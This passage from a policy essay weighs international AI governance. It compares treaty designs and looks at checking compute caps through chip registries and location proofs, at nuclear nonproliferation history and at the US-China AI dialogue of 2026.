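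| What a country must do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, control exports | Meet the agency's standards and track its advanced chips | Adopt and enforce the common standards |
| What it gains | Frontier hardware and software, and help for poorer members | Large imports of advanced chips | Trade in AI products with other certified countries |
| Who judges it | Central experts, other members and the most powerful states | The international agency | The certifying organisation |
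| Penalty | Expulsion | Loss of chip imports | Import bans, and possibly export bans |
| Weakest point | Members who leave with what they received | Countries that make their own chips | Departure of a large market |

The designs depend to different degrees on authority over AI companies. The two chip-based designs need American control of Nvidia and the cooperation of a few allies. Certification relies on market access as leverage, so the EU and India could contribute as much as the United States, and could even start without US participation.

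### Checking a limit on training

Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed to reach the limit in that time is

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 32,000

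With cooling and other equipment, that many H100s would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size. But a developer could split the work among ten smaller sites, and a training run can't be told from a climate simulation by power use alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

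Inspectors would therefore also want to count chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a data centre claimed 100,000 chips and 2 percent had gone elsewhere, a random sample of 200 would have about a 2 percent chance (0.98<sup>200</sup>) of including none of the missing chips. The sample would not cover chips that had never entered the registry, such as those made in Chinese factories.

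A chip could also help prove its location. A server in Singapore sends it a coded question, and the chip uses a secret key that only it holds to produce the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in under 26 milliseconds. The delay would reveal that someone had diverted a shipment from Johor, unless the smuggler had extracted the key.

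Location does not reveal what a chip is doing. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. The best evidence would come from a meter on the chip that counted operations and couldn't be altered by the owner. Current H100s have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

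Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. He concludes that the tools most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Chipmaking is now concentrated enough for a few governments to require these tools, but he concludes that this may not last much longer than it takes to build them. Governments could sign an agreement sooner if they accepted weaker evidence of compliance. The superpowers accepted such evidence in the 1970s, when they relied largely on satellites to check arms limits because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections.

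Some proposals go beyond checking and would let an outside party switch a chip off by withholding a digital licence. If Washington controlled the licences, every foreign buyer would face the risk that European hospitals discovered in June 2026, but with hardware the buyer owns. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make such a system easier to accept.

### The nuclear record

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed,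 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan had clear conditions and strict inspections, but Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its own atomic programme first, then trust Washington to disarm. Moscow could also expect to have its own bomb soon, so the American monopoly gave Washington less leverage than it seemed to. Withholding help didn't stop Britain either, which tested its own bomb in 1952 after Congress ended atomic cooperation in 1946.

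Washington did better with countries that depended on it. In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for a nuclear power station and the wider relationship, including American military protection. Seoul dropped the plan in early 1976. Taiwan, which relied on American reactor fuel and arms, promised the same year not to extract plutonium. When a Taiwanese scientist revealed in 1988 that secret work had continued, American pressure led Taiwan to shut down the research reactor involved.

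*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, tested whether such cases were typical. Miller combined a statistical analysis of which countries had started nuclear weapons programmes with a new list of American sanctions and histories of individual programmes. He compared the periods before and after the late 1970s because Congress then passed laws that cut aid to countries trading in certain nuclear technology without full inspections, which made the threat of sanctions credible.

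Miller found that sanctions had rarely stopped a programme already under way, but that from then on countries with close economic and security ties to the United States were much less likely to start one. The states that still tried were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington actually imposed usually failed. The general sanctions record has the same bias, because threats that work leave few traces.

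The effect of the threats is hard to separate from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was gaining members in the same years and rewarded them with help on nuclear power. Many of the dependent countries also relied on American troops or arms. Losing access to Claude would hurt a country much less than losing military protection, so the threat of losing AI access alone should deter less than Miller's results suggest.

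China today resembles the Soviet Union of 1946 more than it resembles South Korea. It has capable developers, expects to overcome its chip shortage, and would have to stop work already under way. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia are more like the countries that Miller found Washington could deter. Leverage might therefore persuade such countries not to start unregulated frontier projects, or to accept inspections of their data centres, but do little to limit China, whose developers are closest behind America's.

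Turning American leverage into international rules would require other suppliers to cooperate. After Congress tightened nuclear export conditions in 1978, India refused the new inspections, the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and France took over the supply. American officials had tried to prevent buyers from switching suppliers in this way by forming a group of nuclear exporters in 1975, after India's first nuclear test. The Soviet Union was a founding member because it didn't want more nuclear powers either. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement with China on who may buy Huawei's chips and which models are too dangerous to publish. Without one, a country that the United States refuses to supply can buy from China.

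### What Washington has obtained from Beijing

The US and China have been talking about AI since Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on governing AI (SCMP, 2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a direct channel for AI incidents. It did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

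In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would not oblige either government to test anything, but if both tested for the same dangers in similar ways, they could later agree on a common threshold.

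Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said on television that they had reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations", but he did not say what these were. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

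None of this limits how either country develops AI. There is no cap on training, no requirement to test, and no inspector. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

There is no visible sign that China conceded something it would otherwise have refused, or received something in return, as one would expect if American leverage had produced these agreements. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that on 6 November China's chief trade negotiator expressed "serious concern" to American officials about recent restrictions. Washington announced tighter chip rules ten days later, but Xi still met Trump and reached the understanding that Bessent described. Beijing had also accepted a narrower version of the idea before the latest chip restrictions, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that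 humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Shared interest explains the results better than leverage does. Neither government wants a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent to look like an attack by the other, and a telephone line costs almost nothing. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators even thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. The United States is also the side reluctant to agree on wider rules, and a government can't use its leverage to obtain rules it does not want. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

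### Whether to start at home

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps, starting with the companies. Outside evaluators would work inside AI developers, then the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and then countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

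The order makes sense because the early steps sacrifice little if rivals do not follow. An evaluator inside Anthropic need not delay a model, whereas a cap on training would use up the American lead within months. Evaluators would also produce working tests and people who know how to run them, which an international agreement would need. Companies would find it harder to coordinate the pace of development alone, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break American competition law. A home government's authority would help because Congress could permit such an agreement or impose the same pace on everyone.

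Domestic regulation has helped produce international rules before. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. American companies, including DuPont, the largest producer, later supported international limits, partly so that foreign competitors would face them too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut production, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries more time to comply. China and India joined after the members set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay the costs of complying.

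But CFCs had substitutes, and no government thought CFCs would decide who led the world. Kratsios and Trump treat AI as a race, and so do many people who worry about its dangers. For the expensive steps, a conditional promise would be safer than going first. Congress could pass a law that capped training runs only once China had adopted the same cap and inspectors had confirmed it. The cap would not apply to American companies if China refused, and China would know what it had to do. Congress has not considered such a law, and the promise would mean little until the inspectors had tools they could trust.

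### Who gets to make the rules

Rules that one government writes for others raise a question of legitimacy. A Kenyan company might lose access to chips because of a standard on which Kenya had no vote. Developing countries objected on similar grounds to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. Belfield expects the same objection to his chip agreement and thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. Rules written by the United States would be especially awkward to defend while Trump tells the United Nations that he will not accept rules from anyone else.

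Rules that stop a dangerous model protect people in Kenya too, whoever voted on them. But this is a stronger argument for good rules than for American ones, and it does not help a government judge whether a particular restriction serves safety or protects OpenAI's market. Countries that suspect a restriction protects OpenAI's market will look for ways around the rules, so doubts about legitimacy also weaken compliance.

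Backovsky and Bryson offer a better answer in *Going Nuclear?*, attributing the success of nuclear controls to American leadership combined with an institution that other countries trusted. The IAEA's staff were independent enough to contradict Washington. In 2003, the agency's director told the Security Council that inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence to support American claims about nuclear weapons. The United States invaded anyway, but the IAEA's reports kept their value because governments could see that the agency didn't simply repeat the American view.

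An institution like this can still give powerful countries extra weight. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest weighted votes or permanent seats so that frontier AI states will take part. They also think a small group of states could start the institution and admit others later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has only about 40 members. Most of the world's countries apply its standards because banks avoid countries on its blacklist, though many resent having had no say.

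The harder requirement is for the home government to accept limits on its own power. Other countries would have more reason to trust certification if the organisation could also refuse to certify the United States, and if an American president could not cut off a certified country over an unrelated dispute. Washington would give up some of its freedom to use its control over chips and models in return for other governments' willingness to accept rules backed by that control.
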